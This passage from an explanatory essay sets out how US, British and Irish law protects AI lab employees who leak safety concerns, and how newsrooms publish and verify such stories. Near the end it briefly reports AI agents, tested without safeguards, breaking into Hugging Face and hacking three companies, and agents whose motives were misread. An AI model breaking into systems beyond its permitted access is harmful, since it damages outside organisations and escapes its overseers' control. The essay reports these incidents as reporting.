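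The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, so the company might still sue over the NDA. It does not excuse someone who obtained the information by unauthorised access. Employers have to mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information. According to a summary of the law, *Title 18, §1833*, a company that leaves it out can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret case.

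If the company told investors that it tests every model before release, the engineer could go to the SEC, as Haugen did. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in 2024 relied on this rule, according to LawAI.

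An engineer who wants the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation has to contact the SEC before her employer punishes her. An employee who wins a retaliation case under the Act is entitled to double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

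Employees of listed companies can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports to managers, federal agencies and members of Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California ruled that the act does not protect disclosures to the press, because the media are not among the recipients it lists. Boeing had fired the two auditors who brought the case after they spoke to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about weak controls on the company's computer systems.

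### Bills in Congress

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give the San Francisco engineer more protection for reports to managers or government officials, but not for reports to the media or watchdog groups. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they can't name a law it broke. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model. No contract could waive these rights.

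The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has to consider it first. By June 2026, thirteen months after the bill was referred to that committee, nothing further had happened to it, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. That June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered the amendment the bill's best chance of a vote and noted that the new version also covers contractors.

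Other proposals in Congress could strengthen or weaken employees' protections. In October, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill to protect people who expose wrongdoing at companies regulated by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for that period. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Californian staff could lose some of their protection if Congress did not replace it with an equivalent.

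Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### London

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects some disclosures to the press. The worker must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and danger to anyone's health or safety. A danger can qualify even if no law has been broken.

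The engineer needs to show more than a remote risk. The act refers to someone's safety that "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a suspected breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more than a possibility. If a tribunal applied the same reading to danger, she would have to explain why the untested model probably endangers people.

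If she can, the act protects her when she tells her manager, or a lawyer while getting legal advice. She can also go to a "prescribed person", a regulator on an official list, if the matter falls within that regulator's field and she reasonably believes her report is substantially true. The list covers fields such as data protection, finance and workplace safety, but a skipped AI test doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

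Section 43G covers wider disclosures, including those to reporters. The engineer must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must also meet one of these conditions:

- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing
- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them
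- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence if she tells it first

Finally, it must be reasonable in all the circumstances to tell that particular recipient. A tribunal looks at who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, what the employer did about any earlier report, and whether the employee followed the company's own procedure. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. An engineer would have a fair case for calling a newspaper if she had told her manager and heard nothing for a few weeks, but not if she had waited only an afternoon.

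Section 43H removes the need for an earlier report if the problem is "exceptionally serious". Helping someone make a biological weapon would surely qualify, but the engineer knows only that the company failed to check whether its model could do this. She would learn whether a tribunal considered that failure exceptionally serious only after she had spoken to the reporter.

If a newsroom pays an employee for an interview, or for consulting, as a CBS producer paid Wigand, her employer could argue that she spoke for money and broke the ban on personal gain.

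### Dublin

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers danger to health or safety in much the same words as the British act. It also implements the EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937), which has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

This link helps the engineer because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Skipping a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could therefore be a breach. The act does not name each test a company must run, so the company could argue that its other evaluations were enough. But the directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. The directive also protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, so the engineer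 can be protected even if she is unsure about the law.

She could report to her manager, to an Irish authority, or to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models and opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Irish law also protects what she tells a lawyer or trade union official while getting advice.

Under Article 15 of the directive, one way to qualify for going public is to report to an authority first, with or without telling the employer, and get no appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond after it acknowledges a report, or six in justified cases. If the engineer reported on 1 September 2026 and the authority acknowledged her report a week later, she might have to wait until 8 December, or until March 2027 if the six-month limit applied. The company might have replaced the model by then.

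She can skip the wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She can also go public without reporting to an authority if a report would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is involved in the breach.

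In Britain, an earlier report to the employer alone can meet the requirement to report before going to the press. Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive generally requires an earlier report to an authority, though EU countries may set more generous rules. Unlike British law, the directive does not require a tribunal to decide whether going to the press was reasonable overall.

An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report, since her company also offers the model in Europe, but she could not count on the same protection. Section 1833(b) covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States, not to those in Brussels, and a California court would not apply Irish employment law to her dismissal.

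The European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, also binds Britain and Ireland. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist confidential tax documents of the firm's clients. The documents did not show that anyone had broken the law, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his rights because the public interest in the information outweighed the harm to PwC. The ruling can help a lawyer defend an employee in court, but Halet won only after years of appeals, and an engineer may not be able to go that long without a salary.

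| If the engineer tells | San Francisco | London | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protection if she reasonably suspects a violation, including of the company's framework; for danger alone, only if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | Protection if she reasonably believes that people are likely to be in danger or that the company broke a legal duty | As in London, and also for a suspected breach of the AI Act |
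| An authority | Same as for a manager; trade-secret immunity only for a suspected violation | Protection if a prescribed person covers the matter; otherwise the conditions for wider disclosure apply | Protection for a report to the right Irish authority or the AI Office |
| A lawyer | Confidential advice; trade-secret immunity for a suspected violation | Protection while she gets legal advice | Protection while she gets legal advice |
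| A reporter | No whistleblower statute clearly protects her | Protection if she meets the conditions of section 43G or 43H | Protection after an authority fails to act in time, or sooner in an emergency or if reporting would be risky or futile |

### When an NDA is unenforceable

In London and Dublin, an NDA can't stop the engineer from making a protected disclosure. Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act makes any agreement void as far as it tries to do so, and Irish law has a similar rule. If she meets the conditions for protection, she can give a reporter a page showing that the company skipped the test. The rest of the NDA stays in force, so it still covers any pages she adds about how the company trains its models.

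The directive also protects someone who reveals a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe that doing so was necessary to expose the breach. It protects people who took documents they could already open at work, but not people who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get documents.

American law has no general rule on what an AI lab employee can tell a reporter. Courts usually let adults sign away their right to speak, and refuse to enforce an NDA only if doing so would violate an important public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict how a judge will apply such doctrines to a particular case. Statutes are clearer about disclosures to certain recipients. An employer can't use an NDA to stop an employee from talking to the SEC, or to stop a covered employee in California from talking to the attorney general.

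One California law doesn't limit disclosures to a list of recipients. Since 2022, it has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop departing employees from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace. Legislators wrote it mainly to address harassment and discrimination, but it also covers any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. If skipping the test violated SB 53, a former employee could argue that her separation agreement can't stop her from telling a newspaper. She could lose, because a court might not count a skipped test as something that happened "in the workplace", and the law still lets employers protect trade secrets.

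Even an NDA that no court would enforce can keep an employee quiet if she can't afford to defend a lawsuit.

### What an employee can still lose

An engineer whose report the law protects can still be fired and have to challenge the dismissal afterward. The company will rarely admit that it fired her for reporting. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell which account is true.

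SB 53 makes such cases easier to win. The employee only has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. An employee's claim for damages is a bigger threat to the company than the state's own penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 counts as large.

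Reporting a concern inside the company also carries risk. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel and monthly updates on the investigation. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, developers must also share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. LawAI observes that a company could often work out who wrote a report, because few people may use the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief, so an honest but poorly supported report could leave her with no claim under the law.

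No employment law restores everything a whistleblower can lose. The engineer may forfeit unvested equity, and a dismissed worker on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Her husband may work at the same lab, and SB 53, unlike the EU directive, does not protect relatives whom an employer could punish through their own jobs. If she talked to a reporter in San Francisco, the lab could also sue her over the NDA and trade secrets, and in an extreme case prosecutors could charge her with a crime.

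In practice, many sources rely on anonymity instead of the law, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. If the company works out who spoke, a source in California has almost no legal protection.

### Should the law protect disclosure to the press?

Those who would protect only disclosures to authorities worry first about theft of company secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring an employee who knew them. Publication could also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon might teach someone to repeat it. An official can receive the same details in confidence, demand the company's records and check the claim before it causes public alarm. LawAI adds that companies may object less to a whistleblower law if it protects only disclosures made through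 a secure government channel.

This argument depends on the authority acting, and LawAI's own analysis of SB 53 casts doubt on that. The state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company broke no law. No federal agency has established authority over such risks. If the engineer reported a danger that was legal, the attorney general might agree with her but be unable to act, and SB 53 would keep her report out of public records.

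*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But a report that only officials see does not help voters judge how well they responded. New York State and CMS had complaints about Theranos long before The Wall Street Journal published its article. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissals in October exposed the risks of self-policing, and an employee who agrees will not find an internal channel reassuring.

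Press reports can also prompt official investigations. Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told newspapers in 2018 how it had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. According to Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Wylie risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements, and his account triggered a series of federal inquiries.

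Legislators could protect employees who go to the press as a last resort without protecting every leak. The British and EU rules already exclude most of what worries the labs, since an engineer who published instructions for making a weapon, or sold training methods to a competitor, would fail their tests of reasonableness, necessity or personal gain. Britain has had its rules since 1999, and Google DeepMind grew in London under them. That is only modest evidence that labs can operate successfully under such a law, because nobody has measured how often AI staff rely on it.

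The better objection to the European approach is that an engineer has to judge whether a danger is imminent or a disclosure is reasonable before she speaks, and a tribunal may disagree a year later. American legislators could reduce that uncertainty by protecting a short statement to the press that a company skipped a named safety test, once an authority has had a fixed number of days to act. The public would learn of the problem, while the technical details would stay with people who can keep them secret. Companies would still object that a mistaken engineer could do great damage with one sentence, so the law would need to require reasonable grounds for the statement, as the British and EU rules do.

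## What the law lets a reporter publish and keep secret

Under American law, an engineer's NDA does not bind a reporter who never signed it, so a newspaper that receives a leaked test report is in a much stronger position than the employee who leaked it. Before the story runs, the newspaper's lawyer has to work out whether the paper may publish the material, whether a court could make the reporter name the source, and whether the company could make the story too expensive to run.

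### Orders that stop publication

A prior restraint is a court order that forbids publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the US government sought one against two newspapers that had begun publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The war was still going on, but the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified a ban.

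Commercial secrets carry even less weight. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), Ford sued Robert Lane, a student who ran a website about the company, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Anonymous sources, probably current and former employees, had mailed him internal documents or left them at his house or truck. He published a memo on Ford's fuel economy and emissions strategy and an article about quality problems with a Mustang engine. When Ford said it would sue, he put about forty more documents online. He knew Ford's employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

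Judge Nancy Edmunds found substantial evidence that Lane had broken Michigan's trade-secret law, but refused to stop him publishing. She followed a 1996 appeals ruling that let Business Week use documents a court had sealed in a dispute between Procter & Gamble and Bankers Trust. Under that ruling, a court can forbid publication only if publishing would threaten "an interest more fundamental than the First Amendment itself", and a company's commercial interests do not qualify. Ford did not appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that gives journalists legal help.

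An AI lab might still get a court to delay a story. A temporary order kept Lane from publishing for thirteen days before Edmunds ruled, and a similar delay could give a lab enough time to release the model that the story warns about. In 2012 a Louisiana judge temporarily stopped a business reporter from emailing a private company's financial results to subscribers, but a federal court later sided with the reporter, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *prior restraint doctrine may preclude enjoining a newspaper from publishing*.

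Edmunds's ruling also does not bind other courts. In a later decision quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, a court called the rule on prior restraints "murky" for trade secrets. Edmunds decided only whether to ban publication. She did not rule out damages, and she noted that prosecutors might have a case against Lane.

The engineer could not rely on the ruling. Edmunds stressed that Lane had no confidentiality agreement with Ford. According to the legal website Internet Library's summary of the case, a court can order an employee who has such an agreement to keep a trade secret. Lane's sources were safe mainly because he did not know who they were. He had agreed to most of the temporary order's terms, including giving Ford a sworn account of where he got each document.

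European law gives sources more protection. Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, including press freedom, or who revealed wrongdoing to protect the public interest. It protects both employees and newspapers from bans and claims for damages. National courts still decide how much weight to give the secret, so a newsroom can't predict the result with certainty.

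### Material that someone took unlawfully

In 1993 someone illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. Local radio stations broadcast the tape, and the officials sued. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters because they had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had aired a matter of public concern.

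Clary, Griffin and colleagues explain in *A Journalist’s Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained* that the same principles probably apply to stolen documents. Since *Bartnicki*, courts have mostly asked whether the reporter became involved before or after the source broke the law. In 2021 an appeals court protected the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that had allegedly paid $5,000 for documents three days after someone took them. But in 2000 another appeals court allowed a suit against a Texas television station. Its reporter had told a man who was secretly taping his neighbour's calls not to edit the tapes, so that nobody could question their authenticity.

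A reporter who helps steal information can harm the source and the newspaper as well as themselves. *News Gathering Practices After Bartnicki v. Vopper* (Rogers and Grubbs, 2002) describes how a Cincinnati Enquirer reporter broke into the voicemail system of the banana company Chiquita with help from one of its lawyers. The reporter pleaded guilty to two crimes and, as part of his plea deal, identified the lawyer to prosecutors. The newspaper apologised on its front page for three days and paid Chiquita $10 million.

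A reporter can therefore ask an engineer for a test report she already has, but asking her to copy one next week is riskier. The Student Press Law Center's *To publish or not to publish* (2026) advises journalists that they probably shouldn't publish stolen material if they asked for it before the theft. The law is less clear if the engineer's job allows her to open the report, so that copying it breaks company rules but involves no hacking. Rogers and Grubbs think a reporter who encouraged her might be liable. But Clary and colleagues cite a 2001 ruling in which a Florida appeals court protected a reporter who had asked a source for confidential business documents.

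The Supreme Court left open whether *Bartnicki* protects the publication of trade secrets. A story about a skipped safety test has a good chance of protection, because Justice Stephen Breyer, whose vote the majority needed, stressed that the tape revealed a threat of physical harm to others. A story explaining how a lab trains its models would be harder to defend. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held that *Bartnicki* did not protect someone who had published the code that stops people copying DVDs, a technical trade secret of no public concern.

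*Bartnicki* may not protect someone who has promised secrecy. Congressman James McDermott gave newspapers an illegal recording of a call between Republican leaders. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that he had no First Amendment right to do so because, as a member of the House ethics committee, he had a duty of confidentiality. An engineer who signed an NDA is more like McDermott than like the radio stations in *Bartnicki*, because the engineer also has a duty of confidentiality.

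### Making a reporter name the source

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury about crimes they have witnessed or heard about. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, wrote separately that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony in each case. Many lower courts have since used his opinion to give reporters some protection, especially in civil suits. Congress has never passed a federal shield law, which would let reporters refuse to identify their sources or hand over unpublished material. The House passed one, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not.

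Most states have shield laws. California's, which is part of its constitution, prevents judges from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source, which could mean fines or jail. Apple tested this protection after two websites, PowerPage and Apple Insider, reported in November 2004 that it was planning a device for recording music on its computers. Much of the information seemed to come from slides marked "Apple Need-to-Know Confidential". Apple sued the unknown leakers and got permission to subpoena the websites and the company that hosted PowerPage's email.

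In *O'Grady v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2006), the California Court of Appeal blocked the subpoenas. It ruled that federal law forbade the email company to hand over messages in a civil suit, and that the shield law covered news websites. It also ruled that the websites had a constitutional privilege, which a court can override only after weighing five factors.

| What the court weighs | How it came out for Apple | What an AI lab could try |
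|---|---|---|
| Whether the reporter is a party to the suit | Against, because Apple had not sued the websites | Sue the newsroom too |
| Whether the source's name is central to the claim | In favour | Make the same argument |
| Whether the company has tried every other way to find the source | Decisively against | Search its logs and question staff under oath first |
| How important it is to protect the source | Against, because the planned product was newsworthy | Argue that the leak exposed valuable technology |
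| How strong the company's case is | Slightly in favour, because someone had probably leaked a trade secret | Make the same argument |

Apple argued that the public has no right to know a company's trade secrets. The judges replied that calling dangerous business practices confidential "cannot drain them of compelling public interest". They compared publishing a company's code to publishing a miller's secret cereal recipe, and the websites' articles to reporting that a new cereal was on the way. A story that a model had failed a safety test would be more like reporting that the cereal makes people ill. After the ruling, IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, noted that the balance might change if a more valuable secret were at stake.

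Even a lab that won on all five points could not have a California court hold a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source. The lab would do better to sue in federal court under the federal trade-secret law, because state shield laws do not bind judges in cases about federal law.

A reporter who refuses to name a source can be fined. In 2017 Catherine Herridge reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a scientist who was never charged. Chen sued the government for leaking information about her and subpoenaed Herridge for her sources. When Herridge refused to name them, a judge fined her $800 a day. Stern (2026) reports in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that a judge suspended the fine in August and returned the $14,400 Herridge had paid, and that the Supreme Court could decide as early as December whether to take the case.

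Stern, who works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, argues that leaving the ruling against Herridge in place would make it easy for people in civil suits to unmask sources. That may be too strong, because Chen, unlike Apple, had convinced the judge that she had tried other ways to find the leaker. But a lab that can afford to question dozens of employees under oath could probably do the same.

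In Britain, a reporter can sometimes keep a source secret even when barred from publishing the story. In 1989 William Goodwin, a trainee journalist at *The Engineer*, learned from a source about a company's confidential financial plan. British courts banned publication, ordered him to reveal the source and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the order to name the source violated his freedom of expression, partly because the ban on publication had already protected most of the company's interests.

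### Searches and subpoenas since 2025

The US government has recently pursued reporters' sources more aggressively. Its investigations concern leaks from the government, not from companies, but they show what investigators can learn from a reporter's records.

In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed Justice Department rules that had protected journalists from having to testify or give up records in leak investigations. On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took six devices, including her phone, two laptops and a watch. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Justice Department had never before searched a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation (*In the matter of the search of the real property and premises*, 2026).

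The agents were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor Natanson had communicated with on Signal, not Natanson herself. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026) reports that the agents had arrested him on 8 January, six days before the search. They had found him without her help, and the search put her other sources at risk of discovery.

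Judge William Porter stopped the government from examining the devices and ruled in February that the court would examine them instead. He criticised prosecutors for applying for the warrant without mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches for journalists' material. On 4 May another judge upheld his ruling and found that the act barred the government from searching the protected material.

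In June the Justice Department also withdrew subpoenas that would have made Washington Post and Wall Street Journal reporters testify to a grand jury, according to Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026) in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*. In July it agreed to withdraw others that sought New York Times reporters' call and text records. A judge then ordered prosecutors to produce their internal communications about the leak investigation, according to Deese (2026) in *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications*.

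Investigators can sometimes seek a reporter's records from someone else, such as a phone company. In November 2025 the department demanded freelance reporter Matthew Cole's phone records from AT&T, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. Three months later it subpoenaed Cole himself for testimony and notes, and he objected, according to the tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*.

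Prosecutors also obtained an order for LinkedIn's data on a group of journalists. In November 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously blocked the order as "substantially overbroad" because it would have exposed unrelated sources. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls the decision a big deal in *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026). But the appeals court told the lower court to narrow the order, so prosecutors may still get some of the data.

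### Finding the source without the reporter

A lab can search its own computers for the source of a leak, though it can't search a reporter's home. The judges in *O'Grady* in effect gave employers a list of ways to investigate. They said Apple had interviewed 29 employees who knew about the slides, and all of them denied leaking. The court asked why Apple had not questioned any of them under oath, when lying would be a crime. It also asked whether Apple's logs could show that someone had printed the file, copied it to a disc or memory stick, or sent it through a private email account.

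Genentech, a biotechnology company that supported Apple, complained that investigating employees would upset the whole workforce. The court answered that a company could not avoid this disruption by shifting the burden to journalists. It also refused to let the courts become "a tool and adjunct of an employer's personnel department". The ruling protects reporters by requiring companies to investigate their employees first.

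An AI lab in 2026 is likely to keep far better records of who opens and copies its files than Apple did in 2004. Suppose thirty people opened a test report, but only two of them copied it in the week before the story. The company can question those two and check their work phones and laptops, so the reporter's refusal to name the source will do little to protect them.

If the lab sues unknown leakers, it can also ask a judge to let it subpoena outside companies. The law that protected PowerPage's emails covers the contents of messages, so it does not stop a provider from giving a private company records of who contacted whom and when. A judge could still block the subpoena to protect the press, but only if someone objects in time. A source who writes to a reporter from a personal account may therefore leave a record of the contact even if no one reads the message.

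Even a careful newsroom can't erase what the employer's system recorded before the source got in touch.

### Making a story too expensive

A large AI lab would struggle to win a libel suit in the United States. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, public figures have had to prove that a newspaper published a false statement knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly count as public figures in a dispute about AI safety.

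A newsroom with an annual budget of $3 million may withdraw a true story rather than risk closure if defending it through trial would cost $2 million. Lawyers call a suit meant to have this effect a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation.

California passed a law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation) in 1992. If a company sues a newspaper over speech on a public issue, the newspaper can ask the judge to dismiss the suit, and the company must then show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. While the judge decides, the company usually can't demand documents or testimony, so it can't use the suit to look for the newspaper's source. If the judge dismisses the suit, the company pays the newspaper's legal fees. Most other states have similar laws, but their strength varies.

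An engineer can use California's law too, but it may not help her much. If the lab sues her for breaking her NDA, it can show that it has a reasonable case by producing the contract she signed. The newspaper's protection is also limited, because the state law does not apply to federal claims and there is no federal equivalent. A lab could sue both of them under federal trade-secret law without disputing the story's accuracy. CBS feared a similar suit when it held back its interview with Jeffrey Wigand.

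The EU adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits in 2024, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law. It is called Daphne's Law, after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than forty libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Under the directive, judges can dismiss a clearly unfounded claim early, make the claimant pay the journalist's costs and impose penalties. EU courts can also refuse to enforce a judgment from an abusive suit outside the EU. The rules apply only to cases with a cross-border element, which would include an American lab suing an Irish newspaper. Britain's equivalent, passed in 2023, covers only reporting on economic crime, so it would not help with most stories about AI safety.

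### If lab secrets became national-security information

The US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so most of an AI lab's secrets are ordinary trade secrets, although a lab that does classified work for the government also holds some state secrets. Congress could change this by treating the most dangerous AI research like nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

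Newsrooms would lose some of their protection against prior restraints, which are court orders that block publication, if a story explained how to make a weapon of mass destruction. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A court might also block a story explaining how an AI model helps people make a biological weapon.

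The source would be in much greater danger. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing national defence information, and courts have not let leakers argue in their defence that the public benefited. Reality Winner, a contractor who gave a news site a single classified report, was sentenced to more than five years. The act's wording could cover publishers too. No newspaper has been convicted under it, but Clary and colleagues warn that *Bartnicki* may offer less protection for national defence information and that merely possessing some material can be a crime.

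The government would also find it easier to justify searching a newsroom. The Privacy Protection Act normally prevents such a search if the only reason for it is that a reporter received secret documents, but it makes an exception if the reporter is suspected of a crime involving national defence information.

Some of this secrecy would be justified, but the most alarming safety findings would also be the most likely to be classified. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but a reporter who can't see a document can't check whether they obeyed. A narrower law could protect model weights and instructions for making weapons while letting reporters publish that a test took place, that the model failed it, and who approved the release.

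## Accuracy, independence and the cost of leaks

American law lets a newspaper publish most of what an AI lab would rather hide, but its reporters still have to understand the material. Labs can also object that newspapers have their own interests in the story, and that even an accurate leak can do harm.

### Checking a technical story

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q*, whose model could solve maths problems at a schoolchild's level. Reuters had two unnamed sources, who described the letter as one factor in the firing.

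The usual checks settled little. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not answer the news agency's questions. Outside experts could discuss what progress in mathematics might lead to, but they had never used the model. OpenAI declined to comment. Soon afterwards, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

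The story's technical claims have held up better than its explanation of Altman's firing. Reuters reported in 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. In September of that year, OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, which was much better at mathematics than its predecessors. But in March 2024 OpenAI had announced that the law firm WilmerHale found that the board did not fire Altman out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The company published only a summary of that inquiry, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Readers in 2023 had fair grounds for believing that the project existed but weaker grounds for believing that it explained the firing, because people who knew about the research may not have known why the directors voted as they did.

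A leaked document would not always settle whether a lab's safety claim is correct. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research.

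A reporter who had obtained the survey could have written an accurate story about the miscounted answer, and many readers would have concluded that the model was dangerous. To avoid misleading them, the reporter would have needed to consult an expert who knew the model's other results and was free to discuss them.

The checks work better when a company has already admitted part of the story. In September 2026 Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs often run models internally without the safeguards they use in public. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) could compare this claim with the labs' own statements. OpenAI had written that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had acknowledged something similar about tests in which its models hacked three companies. Chan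 was more cautious about causation. He called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not point to a specific one.

Experts with full access can get things wrong too. In July, OpenAI misread its own agents' motives until the researchers from METR and Redwood corrected it. Chan said the AI tools investigators used to go through the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

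Researchers have paid more attention to who shapes AI coverage than to whether it is accurate. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), found that nearly 60% of the British news articles they sampled were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. Their study predates ChatGPT, and a story that starts from a press release can still be correct. Nobody appears to have compared a large sample of stories about AI risk with what came out later, which would be hard because for most stories no further information emerges. Reuters' July 2026 article on the Hugging Face break-in is an exception. Its claims with two or more sources held up well, but a single article can't establish how accurate the coverage is overall.

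### Who pays for the reporting

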